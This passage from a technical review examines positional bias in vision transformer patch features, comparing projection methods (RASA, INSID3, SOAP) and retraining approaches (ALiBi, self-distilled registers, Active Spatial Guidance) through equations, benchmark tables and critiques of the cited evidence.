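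The example is easy because position occupies a single channel. In a real network, each positional direction combines many channels, so one has to estimate the directions. When Pawlowsky and colleagues zeroed the four most ramp-like channels of DINOv2-S, which is a projection with four coordinate axes as *U*, the ramp score fell only from 0.86 to 0.84.

### Estimating the directions

#### Predicting row and column

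Venkataramanan and colleagues estimate the directions by training linear predictors of position. Their method, RASA, takes the frozen features of the Franca model and learns two weight vectors, one for the row and one for the column:

$$\hat{r} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_r\cdot\mathbf{z}), \qquad \hat{c} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_c\cdot\mathbf{z})$$

The sigmoid function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss measures how far the two predictions are from the patch's true row and column, scaled to the same range. After training, the Gram–Schmidt procedure turns the weight vectors into two perpendicular unit vectors:

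$$\mathbf{u}_1 = \frac{\mathbf{w}_r}{\|\mathbf{w}_r\|}, \qquad \mathbf{u}_2 = \frac{\mathbf{w}_c - (\mathbf{w}_c\cdot\mathbf{u}_1)\,\mathbf{u}_1}{\|\mathbf{w}_c - (\mathbf{w}_c\cdot\mathbf{u}_1)\,\mathbf{u}_1\|}$$

RASA removes the plane spanned by its two position predictors, trains two new predictors on the remaining features, and repeats. This typically takes up to nine rounds, and Venkataramanan and colleagues use eight, which removes 16 of the 768 directions in the Base model. Each round takes five passes through 17,125 photographs from the VOC dataset. They then merge the projection into the weights of the network's last layer, so it adds no computation at run time.

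One round is not enough because the weights that best predict position usually differ from the direction along which position moves the features. Suppose a feature has two channels, (*p* + *c*, *c*), where *p* is position and *c* is content. The best predictor subtracts the second channel from the first, so its weights point along (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves (*c* + *p*/2, *c* + *p*/2), which still contains position. If *p* and *c* are independent and vary equally, a new predictor can explain a fifth of the variance in position. A second round removes both the remaining position signal and the content. Removing (1, 0), the direction along which position moves the feature, would have left (0, *c*) after one round.

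#### Using a noise image

Cuttano and colleagues estimate the directions from a single image of Gaussian noise, which has no content, so position should account for much of the variation in its features. Their method, INSID3, which segments an object from one marked example, passes the noise through DINOv3 and applies singular value decomposition to the matrix of patch features. The *s* strongest directions form *U*.

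The method removes *s* = 500 of the 1,024 directions in DINOv3-Large. That is far more than position should need, since the positional component in the last layers of DINOv2 lies on a nearly two-dimensional sheet. Every patch of a noise image also has different random pixels, so many of the 500 directions probably describe how the network responds to random texture. The method as described also does not subtract the average feature before the decomposition, so the strongest direction may be close to that average, which is the same at every location. Some of the benefit could come from removing these non-positional parts, and deleting 500 randomly chosen directions would be a useful control.

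#### Comparing photographs with synthetic images

Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, rank principal components by how little they depend on content. They compute the components of each network's patch features over ImageNet, then compare each component's behaviour on 50,000 photographs and 50,000 synthetic images made of noise and smooth gradients. Let *P_n* be the share of photographs in which the component is positive at location *n*, and *Q_n* the same share for synthetic images. The semantic invariance score is the average over all *N* locations of a measure of agreement:

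$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{2\,[P_nQ_n + (1-P_n)(1-Q_n)]}{\sqrt{P_n^2+(1-P_n)^2}+\sqrt{Q_n^2+(1-Q_n)^2}}$$

A component scores 1 if, in both sets, it is always positive on the right and always negative on the left. It scores 0 if it is always positive in photographs and always negative in synthetic images. If the probability of a positive value rises linearly from 0 at one side to 1 at the other in both sets, the score is about 0.81.

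A component that is positive half the time at every location in both sets scores 0.71, and it could easily encode only content. Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues set their cut-off for positional components only slightly higher, at 0.75.

The cut-off nevertheless separated the networks they tested. All six trained with masked image modelling (DINOv2, DINOv3, iBOT, MAE, CAPI and I-JEPA) had at least two components above it, and the top two were a left–right and a top–bottom pattern. DINO and DeiT-III had none. Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues conclude that masked image modelling causes the bias, but principal components reveal only patterns with a large variance. The ramp probe of Pawlowsky and colleagues scored 0.71 for DINO on micrographs, so DINO also encodes position, apparently in directions with less variance.

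Their projection, called SOAP, shrinks the selected components without deleting them:

$$\hat{\mathbf{z}} = (I - VWV^\top)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The columns of *V* are the principal components, and *W* is a diagonal matrix of weights. The weight is close to the score for components above the cut-off and close to 0 for almost all others. With a weight of 0.8, the first number of each feature in the dog example would shrink from 3 to 0.6 or from −3 to −0.6. The dog's similarity would then be 0.26 to the grass beside it and 0.47 to the other dog, making the other dog the better match.

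| Method | Source of the directions | Directions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Channel zeroing | Four most ramp-like channels | 4 of 384 |
| RASA | Weights of row and column predictors | 16 of 768 |
| INSID3 | Features of one noise image | 500 of 1,024 |
| SOAP | Components that behave alike on photographs and synthetic images | At least 2, shrunk but not deleted |

### Matching from a single example

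The gains are largest in tasks that compare one image with another. Cuttano and colleagues tested the noise-image projection on SPair-71k, a benchmark for keypoint matching. The table gives the percentage of predictions within a normalised distance of 0.10 from the correct point.

| Network | Original features | After projection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 0.3 |
| DINOv3 (Small) | 43.8 | 45.7 | 1.9 |
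| DINOv3 (Base) | 45.0 | 50.0 | 5.0 |
| DINOv3 (Large) | 50.6 | 52.0 | 1.4 |

The projection brings DINOv3-Base almost level with DINOv2, so position explains most of the difference between them in this test. The gap before projection depends on the test, however. Yu and colleagues used the best layer of each network and found the two about equal at keypoint matching without any projection.

For DINOv3-Base, the gain is 3.1 points at a strict threshold of 0.05 and 6.6 points at a loose one of 0.20. This suggests that the projection mainly corrects matches that were far from the right place, since a slight improvement in precision would have helped most at the strict threshold.

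The contrast between DINOv2 and DINOv3 suggests that position takes up a larger share of the feature vector in DINOv3, because cosine similarity, unlike a ramp probe, cannot amplify a weak signal. Cuttano and colleagues suspect Gram anchoring, the DINOv3 loss that stabilises similarities between patches, and mention the different position encoding as another possible cause, but they tested neither. Among the DINOv3 models, Base gains far more than Small or Large, which a shared loss or encoding does not explain.

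Another possibility is that a noise image reveals the positional directions of DINOv3 better than those of DINOv2. The ramp probe scores 0.89 on noise for DINOv2, so its noise features do contain position, but perhaps along different directions than in photographs. One could check this by estimating the directions from averages over many photographs and repeating the matching test.

#### Segmentation from one example

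Cuttano and colleagues also measured the effect on segmentation with DINOv3-Large. The projection raised the score on COCO from 54.5 to 57.6 mIoU. It added 2.7 points on PASCAL-Part, where the task is to segment object parts such as a dog's ear. The gain is fairly stable over a wide range of *s*, then levels off and eventually reverses as the projection removes more directions.

Averaging each image's features over transformed copies also helps, but less, and the network has to process every copy. Cuttano and colleagues compared the two approaches on COCO.

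| Method | mIoU |
|---|---|
| No correction | 54.5 |
| Average of 4 views | 55.7 |
| Average of 12 views | 56.5 |
| Projection from 1 noise image | 57.6 |
| Projection from 5 low-content images | 57.7 |
| Projection from 10 low-content images | 57.7 |

The larger sets include black, white and gradient images as well as noise, so the estimate does not depend much on the choice of image.

The projection also improves GF-SAM, a program that Cuttano and colleagues did not design. GF-SAM matches patches between two images and passes the matched points to the segmentation model SAM. With DINOv3 features, the projection raised GF-SAM's score on all nine datasets, from an average of 47.0 to 48.8 mIoU. One of the largest gains was on chest X-rays, from 56.1 to 60.0. This is surprising because Hu and colleagues found that their method did better on X-rays when it kept position for very similar images.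 Whether position is useful seems to depend on the rest of the method as well as on the images.

### With many labelled images

Gains are much smaller when a method can search a large collection of labelled patches. Venkataramanan and colleagues tested RASA by giving each patch the labels of its 30 nearest neighbours among all the patches in a training set. They also trained an ordinary linear probe. The table gives mIoU for the Base version of Franca.

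| Test | Dataset | Without RASA | With RASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | VOC | 76.2 | 76.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | ADE20K | 35.0 | 35.3 |
| Linear probe | VOC | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| Linear probe | ADE20K | 46.0 | 46.0 |

RASA's projection raised the entropy of patch locations within clusters, so the clusters spread more widely over the grid. Segmentation hardly improved, however. After two rounds, the nearest-neighbour scores were 76.2 on VOC and 34.5 on ADE20K, no better than without RASA. The scores peaked at eight rounds and then levelled off.

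Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues found similarly small gains with SOAP in a test that also used 30 neighbours.

| Network | ADE20K, mIoU | VOC, mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 40.25 → 40.81 | 73.34 → 74.07 |
| DINOv3 | 43.85 → 44.58 | 78.46 → 79.43 |
| MAE | 11.88 → 12.65 | 27.99 → 30.39 |
| DINO | 21.21 → 21.21 | 47.32 → 47.32 |

DINO's scores stay the same because none of its components reached the cut-off, so SOAP left its features unchanged.

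The size of the collection probably explains the small gains. With millions of patches, it contains dogs on the left, dogs on the right and grass in both places. A dog patch on the left can then have a neighbour that matches it in both position and content, so the positional signal does little harm. With a single example, such a neighbour may not exist.

SOAP should hardly change linear probe results. As long as every weight in *W* is below 1, the matrix *I* − *VWV*ᵀ has an inverse, so a probe can undo the shrinking by increasing its own weights. Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues found only negligible differences with learned classifiers and recommend nearest neighbours as a better test.

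### Grouping patches within one image

Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues report their largest improvements in finding the main object in a photograph. They used TokenCut, which splits the patches into two groups and treats one as the object. On the ECSSD dataset, intersection over union for DINOv2 rose from 63.9 to 72.6.

Most of this gain probably comes from a change in how TokenCut chooses the object group. TokenCut normally does this by finding the patch with the largest absolute value. For the corrected features, Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues instead used a rule based on a principal component that responds to prominent objects. They also report scores for the corrected features under the standard rule, so the effects of the correction and the new rule can be estimated separately.

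| Network | Original features | SOAP, standard rule | SOAP, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 63.9 | 64.1 | 72.6 |
| DINOv3 | 29.1 | 25.1 | 33.7 |
| iBOT | 56.2 | 58.0 | 60.2 |
| CAPI | 66.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 |
| MAE | 71.1 | 70.7 | 72.1 |
| Franca | 64.9 | 70.8 | 77.0 |

This comparison assumes that the scores for the original features come from the standard rule, as the description implies. If so, the projection alone adds 0.2 points for DINOv2 and lowers the score for DINOv3 by 4 points. Only Franca gains much from it. The drop for DINOv3 fits Cuttano and colleagues' decision to keep its original features for grouping patches within an image.

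The choice of rule also affects the comparison with RASA. Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues report that RASA raised Franca's score to 68.2, compared with 77.0 for SOAP. If the RASA result used the standard rule, it should be compared with SOAP's 70.8 under that rule, which shrinks SOAP's lead from 8.8 points to 2.6. The other RASA figures also need care, because they report exactly the same number for RASA's intersection over union and its F-measure, which is probably a misprint.

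### What a projection deletes along with position

A projection also removes any content that lies along the same direction as position. If bright patches also had a higher first number in the dog example, deleting that number would remove the brightness information too. Subtracting the average feature at each location, the positional component, would keep it. But subtraction fully removes position only if the pattern is the same in every image, while a projection also works if the ramp is steeper in one image than in another.

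Cuttano and colleagues tested whether their projection removes anything useful for matching. They compressed the original and the projected DINOv3 features to the same number of principal components and repeated the SPair-71k test. The projected features were better at every size, by 7.8 points with 32 components and by 2.8 points with nearly all components. The deleted directions therefore contained little that helps match objects. They might still matter for telling textures apart, since the noise image that defined them is random texture.

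Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues show that a projection can hurt performance when it affects too many directions. Most components score above 0.6, so using the raw scores as weights shrinks almost the whole feature vector. On ECSSD, this lowered MAE's score from 72.1 to 62.9 and I-JEPA's from 31.2 to 24.3, compared with using a cut-off. DINOv2 and CAPI did better without the cut-off, but by less than one point.

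#### Regularities in the fitting images

RASA can also remove content that correlates with position in the images used to estimate the directions. Sky tends to be at the top of photographs, so a predictor of a patch's row can use any direction that separates sky from ground, and RASA would then delete part of that distinction. Venkataramanan and colleagues found almost identical results whether they trained RASA on COCO or on ImageNet, and the linear-probe scores did not fall, which suggests that any loss is small. The comparison can't rule out a loss, though, because sky tends to be at the top of the photographs in both datasets.

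Noise images avoid this problem because they have no sky. Comparing them with photographs can also show whether a pattern comes from the network or from the way people take pictures. Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues found that some components were strongest at the centre of photographs but not of synthetic images. They concluded that these components respond to prominent objects, which photographers tend to place in the middle, and used them in the new TokenCut rule.

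Their scores barely changed when they replaced ImageNet with other photograph collections. For DINOv2, the cosine distance between the lists of scores was never above 0.0032. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because most scores are similar numbers above 0.6, and any two lists of such numbers would have a small cosine distance.

#### What remains afterwards

A projection removes only the positional patterns that its estimate captures. RASA's predictors, like the ramp probe, miss a channel that rises equally towards the left and right edges, so such a channel can survive every round. The noise-image method makes no assumption about the pattern's shape and can capture this one if it also appears in the features of noise images.

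Even a perfect linear projection can leave non-linear traces of position. For example, the magnitude of a channel's values may depend on location even if their average does not. The decision trees that segment micrographs could pick up this dependence by checking for large positive or negative values.

Plain areas can also produce false matches after the projection. An almost blank patch on the right, such as (3, 0.1, 0.1), has a similarity of 0.96 to the dog on the right. The projection turns the patch into (0, 0.1, 0.1), but the similarity is still 0.71 because cosine similarity ignores vector length, even when almost nothing is left of the feature. The dot product would avoid this because it gives short vectors low scores.

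Akbari Asanjan and colleagues also found some remaining bias in satellite tiles. After they removed the positional directions, matches at the same grid position were still about twice as common as expected by chance.

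## Can retraining or another position encoding prevent the patterns?

Replacing a network's position encoding and briefly retraining it can remove almost all the ramps that a linear probe finds. Pawlowsky and colleagues did this with DINOv2 and DINOv3. The retrained DINOv2 segments photographs about as well as the original, but it needs more memory and performs worse on large objects at high resolution. Two other methods change less about position. Self-distilled registers mainly remove blocky texture, and Active Spatial Guidance trains a network to infer position from the image.

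### Replacing the encoding with ALiBi

Pawlowsky and colleagues first tried to even out DINOv2's position embedding by tiling or enlarging it, but the features got worse or still had edge effects. They then set the embedding to zero, froze it there, and added an ALiBi penalty to every attention layer. The score between patches *i* and *j* becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{D_h}} - m\,\frac{d(i,j)}{d_{\max}}, \qquad d(i,j) = \sqrt{\delta(r_i-r_j,\,H)^2 + \delta(c_i-c_j,\,W)^2}$$

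where *r* and *c* are a patch's row and column on a grid of *H* rows and *W* columns, and *d*_max is the longest distance on that grid. The function δ(*x*, *n*) = min(|*x*|, *n* − |*x*|) takes the shorter way round, as if opposite edges of the image met. The slope *m* is 1 for every head.

On a 37 by 37 grid, the longest distance is 18 rows and 18 columns, or about 25.5 patches. The score therefore drops by 0.04 for adjacent patches and by 1 for the most distant ones. Since the softmax exponentiates the scores, distance alone can reduce a patch's weight by at most a factor of 2.7, so differences in content can easily outweigh it.

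The network with ALiBi learns to match the direction of the unmodified network's features, using a cosine similarity loss on COCO-Stuff photographs. Training takes 15 passes through the data at 224 by 224 pixels and 5 at 518 by 518. Without the higher-resolution passes, the network with ALiBi failed to separate a cat's head from its body in larger images.

#### Why a biased teacher works

The teacher's features contain the ramps that the student is supposed to lose. Pawlowsky and colleagues used these features anyway because they take little compute and are rich in content, and because the new encoding makes the ramps hard for the student to reproduce.

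The penalty depends only on wrapped distance, which is the same for every pair of patches with the same offset. If the class token and the registers also treat all patches alike, shifting the image by whole patches, with wrap-around, shifts the student's features by the same amount without otherwise changing them, so the student cannot give the same content different features based on position alone.

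In the earlier example, the teacher's feature is (3, 1, 0) for a dog on the right and (−3, 1, 0) for a dog on the left. If the surroundings look the same, the student has to output the same feature for both dogs. The direction that best matches both targets is that of their sum, (0, 2, 0), which contains the dog but not the ramp.

The ramp cancels only if content appears equally often on both sides. Sky usually appears at the top of photographs, so the teacher's features for sky predictably include its "top" value. The student can learn this value as a property of sky and apply it wherever sky appears. This bias would come from photography and would not create a ramp in a micrograph.

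Pawlowsky and colleagues also tried cleaner targets, made by averaging the teacher's features over transformed copies of each image. These took more computation and did not improve the results.

#### How much position remains

The table gives *R*² for the probe that predicts a patch's coordinates, before and after retraining.

| Network | Micrographs | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 0.86 → −0.06 | 0.70 → 0.26 |
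| DINOv3 (Small+) | 0.97 → −0.31 | 0.90 → 0.17 |

On micrographs, the probe now does no better than guessing the centre of the image for every patch. The lower score for DINOv3 does not mean that it contains less position information than DINOv2. Probes for single ramps, including the radial one, also score low on the retrained DINOv2, and none of that model's channels is a near-pure ramp.

The scores on textures are still positive. A score of 0.26 corresponds to a typical error of about a quarter of the image's width. Pawlowsky and colleagues suggest that the probe uses the real gradients in some of these photographs.

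The transfer test supports the conclusion that no shared ramp remains in the retrained DINOv2. With the original DINOv2, a probe fitted on one micrograph scored 0.59 on another. With the retrained model, the score was 0.00 on held-out patches of the same micrograph, −0.71 on another micrograph and −0.56 on a texture.

Every patch of a blank image should have the same feature, but PCA pictures from the retrained DINOv2 showed clear bars. Pawlowsky and colleagues suspected that small rounding errors build up from layer to layer, and the bars disappeared when they added random noise to the distances. PCA stretches any variation to fill the colour range, so the variation behind the bars may have been tiny. White noise images showed no such structure.

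#### Controls: is it the encoding or the retraining?

To check whether retraining alone weakens the ramps, Pawlowsky and colleagues also retrained DINOv2 with a fixed sinusoidal embedding. They set the four most ramp-like channels to zero during training, as they did for ALiBi, but the ramps came back. A sinusoidal embedding gives the student each patch's absolute location, which is enough to copy the teacher's ramps. The comparison with ALiBi relies on PCA pictures, but the difference is in the direction the argument above predicts.

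Another control had no position encoding and showed no positional bias. But it gave identical patches the same features even when they belonged to different things, such as a cat's white shoulder and the white background. ALiBi can give such patches different features because each patch attends slightly more to its own surroundings.

When the heads could learn their own slopes *m*, the features became visibly less uniform. Pawlowsky and colleagues suggest that heads with different ranges can together rebuild a positional pattern over several layers.

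This is puzzling at first, because wrapped distances treat all locations alike whatever the slopes are. One possible explanation is that real photographs do not wrap, so there is a seam where, for example, sky in the top row sits next to ground from the bottom row. A head with a steep slope attends mostly to close neighbours and could detect this mismatch, which would reveal the border. Leaving out the division by *d*_max, which makes the penalty much steeper, also increases the positional bias. One could test the explanation with seamless images, whose opposite edges match. If it is right, retrained networks with learned slopes should then show no pattern.

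#### What happens to segmentation

The following table gives mIoU for linear probes on frozen features.

| Network | VOC2007 | VOC2012 | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 68.0 | 76.2 | 24.0 |
| Retrained, no position encoding | 68.9 | 75.7 | 23.5 |
| Retrained with ALiBi | 69.2 | 76.9 | 23.9 |

Pawlowsky and colleagues trained these probes for a short time, so the scores are lower than in other tests. The three networks score within about one point of each other, too close to rank from one table. Even the network without position encoding does well, so this benchmark is weak evidence on whether a network needs position information. The table covers only DINOv2, and no comparable scores exist for the retrained DINOv3.

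Pawlowsky and colleagues expect the student to outperform its teacher only in tasks where positional bias does real harm. One such task is segmenting micrographs from a few scribbles, where the ALiBi version led by 28 points at the start.

Shifting the test images with wrap-around left the ALiBi score unchanged at 76.9, as expected from the argument about offsets. Rotating them by 90 degrees lowered it to 44.5, slightly below DINOv2's 45.6. On a square grid, this rotation preserves all distances between patches, so for the ALiBi version the drop must come from the rotated pixels inside each patch.

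#### Costs

For a 1,500-pixel square image, the memory needed for a forward pass rises from 240 to 765 MB. Pawlowsky and colleagues trace the whole increase to the matrix of distances between patches. The image has 107 by 107 patches, so the matrix has about 131 million entries, which take up about 525 MB at four bytes each. Doubling the image's side length would make the matrix 16 times as large. A specialised program could compute the distances as needed instead of storing them.

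The loss of coherence is harder to fix. When Pawlowsky and colleagues enlarged an image from 518 to 1,246 pixels, DINOv2 and DINOv3 still gave the parts of a dog's head similar features. The ALiBi version's features depended more on local colour and texture, and the features of the network without position encoding depended on them even more.

The division by *d*_max may contribute. At 1,246 pixels the grid is 89 patches wide, and a step to the next patch adds only 0.016 to the penalty instead of 0.039. The penalty therefore gives less information about which patches are close together. Retraining without the division reduces the problem but increases positional bias.

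Some tasks also lose useful information when position is removed, because layered materials and images from a fixed experimental setup have real spatial structure. For such cases, Pawlowsky and colleagues suggest adding coordinates to the features afterwards, so that the user can decide whether a classifier receives position information.

### Learning from averaged features

Chen and colleagues' self-distilled registers method (PH-Reg) keeps the position encoding and changes the training target. It starts with two copies of a trained network. One copy, the teacher, stays frozen. The other is trained to match the teacher's features, averaged over ten shifted and flipped views of each image.

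The student sees only the original image. It has 16 added registers and learns to match the average in both direction and length:

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \cos(\bar{\mathbf{f}}, \hat{\mathbf{f}}) + \text{MSE}(\bar{\mathbf{f}}, \hat{\mathbf{f}})$$

Here **f̄** is the averaged feature, **f̂** is the student's feature, and MSE is the mean squared error. Training changes only the registers, the position embeddings, the layer that turns pixels into tokens, and the last transformer block. It takes 100 passes through the data on four GPUs and needs no labels.

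Once trained, the PH-Reg student is faster than plain averaging because it needs only one pass per image, with a few extra tokens. In *Upsampling DINOv2 features for unsupervised vision tasks and weakly supervised materials segmentation*, the time per image grows in proportion to the number of views.

With just one register, the student matched its target better on the worst 1% of patches than it did on the median patch without registers. Going from 4 registers to 16 added little.

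#### What averaging can and cannot cancel

Left–right flips average a positional pattern with its mirror image, and shifts average it over nearby positions. The table shows the effect on simple patterns, with and without vertical flips and quarter turns.

| Pattern | Shifts and left–right flips | Shifts, all flips and quarter turns |
|---|---|---|
| Texture that alternates between patches | Mostly cancels | Mostly cancels |
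| Left-to-right ramp | Cancels | Cancels |
| Top-to-bottom ramp | Remains | Cancels |
| Diagonal ramp | Becomes top-to-bottom | Cancels |
| Ramp outward from the centre | Remains | Remains |

The last row corresponds to the bias towards the centre that flipping leaves in DINOv2 features.

Averaging also doesn't fully remove the effect of high-norm tokens. Based on the feature lengths Wang and colleagues measured in DINOv2-giant, a patch that becomes an outlier in only one of ten views adds to the average a vector about three quarters as long as a normal feature. A median would be less sensitive to such outliers, but neither method would remove an outlier that stays on the same spot of the photograph in every view.

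The student still has position embeddings, so it can copy whatever survives in the average. The sinusoidal control was in the same situation, and the ramps came back there. Chen and colleagues did not probe the student for position, so how much position information remains is unknown.

#### Results

PH-Reg improved linear-probe results on every network that Chen and colleagues tested. The table shows mIoU for segmentation and, for depth, the percentage of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth.

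| Network | VOC | ADE20K | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.88 → 75.32 | 35.78 → 38.07 | 64.93 → 68.17 |
| OpenCLIP | 71.31 → 73.25 | 37.68 → 39.32 | 64.86 → 65.32 |
| DFN-CLIP | 71.98 → 72.97 | 36.81 → 39.15 | 64.50 → 65.26 |
| DINOv2 | 84.13 → 84.85 | 47.82 → 48.66 | 82.92 → 86.35 |

Segmentation gains are smaller for DINOv2 than for the CLIP versions, although DINOv2 has far stronger ramps. This fits the analysis above, since averaging removes texture better than it removes ramps. A linear probe with many labels would also hide most of the benefit of removing ramps.

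For segmentation from text descriptions, PH-Reg raised CLIP's average score over eight benchmarks to 41.85, the highest of the methods compared. MaskCLIP, which reads features from CLIP in the same way as PH-Reg's student, scores 32.21. But PH-Reg's teacher uses NACLIP, which changes the last attention layer so that patches attend to their neighbours, and NACLIP scores 39.41 without further training. NACLIP alone therefore provides about three quarters of PH-Reg's 9.64-point gain over MaskCLIP. Averaging, registers and retraining account for the remaining 2.44 points.

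### Training without a position signal

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Active Spatial Guidance*, remove the position encoding and make the network work out location for itself. They train vision transformers with the DINOv3 architecture from scratch, without position embeddings or rotations. During training, two small networks read each patch feature from the last layer and predict the patch's row and column, scaled to between 0 and 1. The training loss is

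$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ell(\hat{r}, r) + \ell(\hat{c}, c)\right]$$

where ℓ is the smooth L1 loss, which equals half the squared error for errors below 1. The weight λ is between 30 and 300, depending on the task and the size of the network. It has to be large because even a predictor that always guesses the centre has a loss of only about 0.05. After training, Liu and colleagues discard the two predictors and keep the network.

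Without a position signal, the network has to infer location from content. For example, sky is usually at the top of the picture, and the edges of neighbouring patches match. White noise has neither clue, so the network's features for it cannot contain a ramp tied to the grid.

However, the loss rewards the network for encoding position in its features, at least for photographs. A patch that looks like sky may get a feature that means "top" even if it shows a reflection in a lake. The method replaces a bias tied to the grid with a position estimate based on content, which could still disturb matching between images. Liu and colleagues did not test matching or run a ramp probe.

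#### Comparison with rotary encoding and ALiBi

Liu and colleagues trained Base networks from scratch on three tasks and averaged the results over four runs. The ADE20K column gives mIoU, and the depth column gives the same measure as before on Hypersim, a dataset of indoor scenes. They tested ALiBi only on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet categories.

| Position information | ImageNet-100, accuracy | ADE20K | Depth |
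|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.64 | 17.36 | 65.23 |
| ALiBi | 65.94 | – | – |
| Learned embedding | 66.01 | 17.91 | 65.44 |
| Rotary | 68.09 | 17.99 | 65.55 |
| Active Spatial Guidance | 72.26 | 19.85 | 68.77 |

Active Spatial Guidance beats rotary encoding by 1.9 points on segmentation and 3.2 on depth, well beyond the variation between runs. The extra loss clearly helps, since the network without it is otherwise identical and scores lowest everywhere. The benefit may not come from better spatial understanding, because predicting patch locations is also an extra training task, which can help any network that learns from few images.

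The segmentation scores are also far below the roughly 47 mIoU of a linear probe on a frozen DINOv2-Base, because these networks had no large-scale pretraining. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method's behaviour at that scale is unknown. The ALiBi baseline used default settings, so its result is weak evidence about the wrapped version that Pawlowsky and colleagues use in a network that already has good features.

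After training only at 224 pixels, Active Spatial Guidance lost 12.2 points of accuracy at 160 pixels, while rotary encoding lost 8.0. Training at several sizes largely solved this problem. Active Spatial Guidance then reached 77.4% accuracy at 416 pixels, compared with 70.8% for rotary encoding.

### Changing the training loss

Another way to prevent the patterns is to leave out the loss that seems to encourage them. Lin and colleagues trained the same architecture from scratch on the same data with the same schedule, once with iBOT's loss on individual patches and once with only DINO's loss on the class token. They measured how much of a network's response to noise recurs from one noise image to the next:

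$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{R}_A \cdot \bar{R}_B}{E}$$

A network's response to one noise image is the keys of all patches, minus their average over the patches. *R̄_A* and *R̄_B* are the average responses to two separate groups of four noise images, and *E* is the average squared length of the eight individual responses. κ is 1 if the network responds identically to every noise image, and about 0 if the responses have nothing in common.

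A strong recurring pattern forms in the middle blocks with either loss. It stays strong to the last block with the patch-level loss but fades with the class-token loss alone. Removing the patch-level loss from an already trained iBOT also made the pattern fade. This is better evidence for the role of the loss than comparisons between published models, which also differ in data and size.

A probe can still detect a faint pattern. DINO scores 0.52 on the ramp probe for white noise, although little of its response recurs by this measure. The patch-level loss also helps with dense tasks. Training DINOv2 without it lowered the ADE20K score by 2.9 points, a larger drop than ALiBi caused in any of the linear-probe tests.

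### What each method costs and what it leaves behind

| | ALiBi fine-tuning | Self-distilled registers | Active Spatial Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A trained network | A trained network | Random weights |
| Training | 20 passes through COCO-Stuff | 100 passes, with ten teacher views per image | Full training, plus about 1% more time |
| Position afterwards | Almost no ramps on micrographs | Not measured; vertical and radial ramps should remain | Not measured; inferred from content |
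| Cost in use | Memory for the distance matrix | 16 extra tokens | None |
| Known losses | Large objects at high resolution | None on segmentation or depth probes | Accuracy at new image sizes, unless trained at several |

The training requirements are not directly comparable. An extra 1% is small for someone training a network anyway, but applying Active Spatial Guidance to a model like DINOv2 would mean repeating its training on 142 million images. The other two methods can reuse that training.

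For micrographs and similar images, only ALiBi fine-tuning, of the three, has direct evidence that it removes the ramps. CLIP's ramps are weak and its texture may not be fixed to the grid, so self-distilled registers address the more relevant problem for that model.

Some tasks do not need retraining. Lin and colleagues used one noise image to find the recurring directions in a network's keys, then scaled them down to match the variance of the other directions. This raised DINOv2-Base's object discovery score on VOC2007 from 47.7 to 65.4, and DINOv3-Base's from 42.5 to 68.1. The correction takes one extra forward pass and leaves the network's weights unchanged.

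Pawlowsky and colleagues have not trained a network with ALiBi from scratch. Their student learned from a teacher that had access to every patch's absolute location, so it is still unknown whether a network can learn features as good as DINOv2's without that information.
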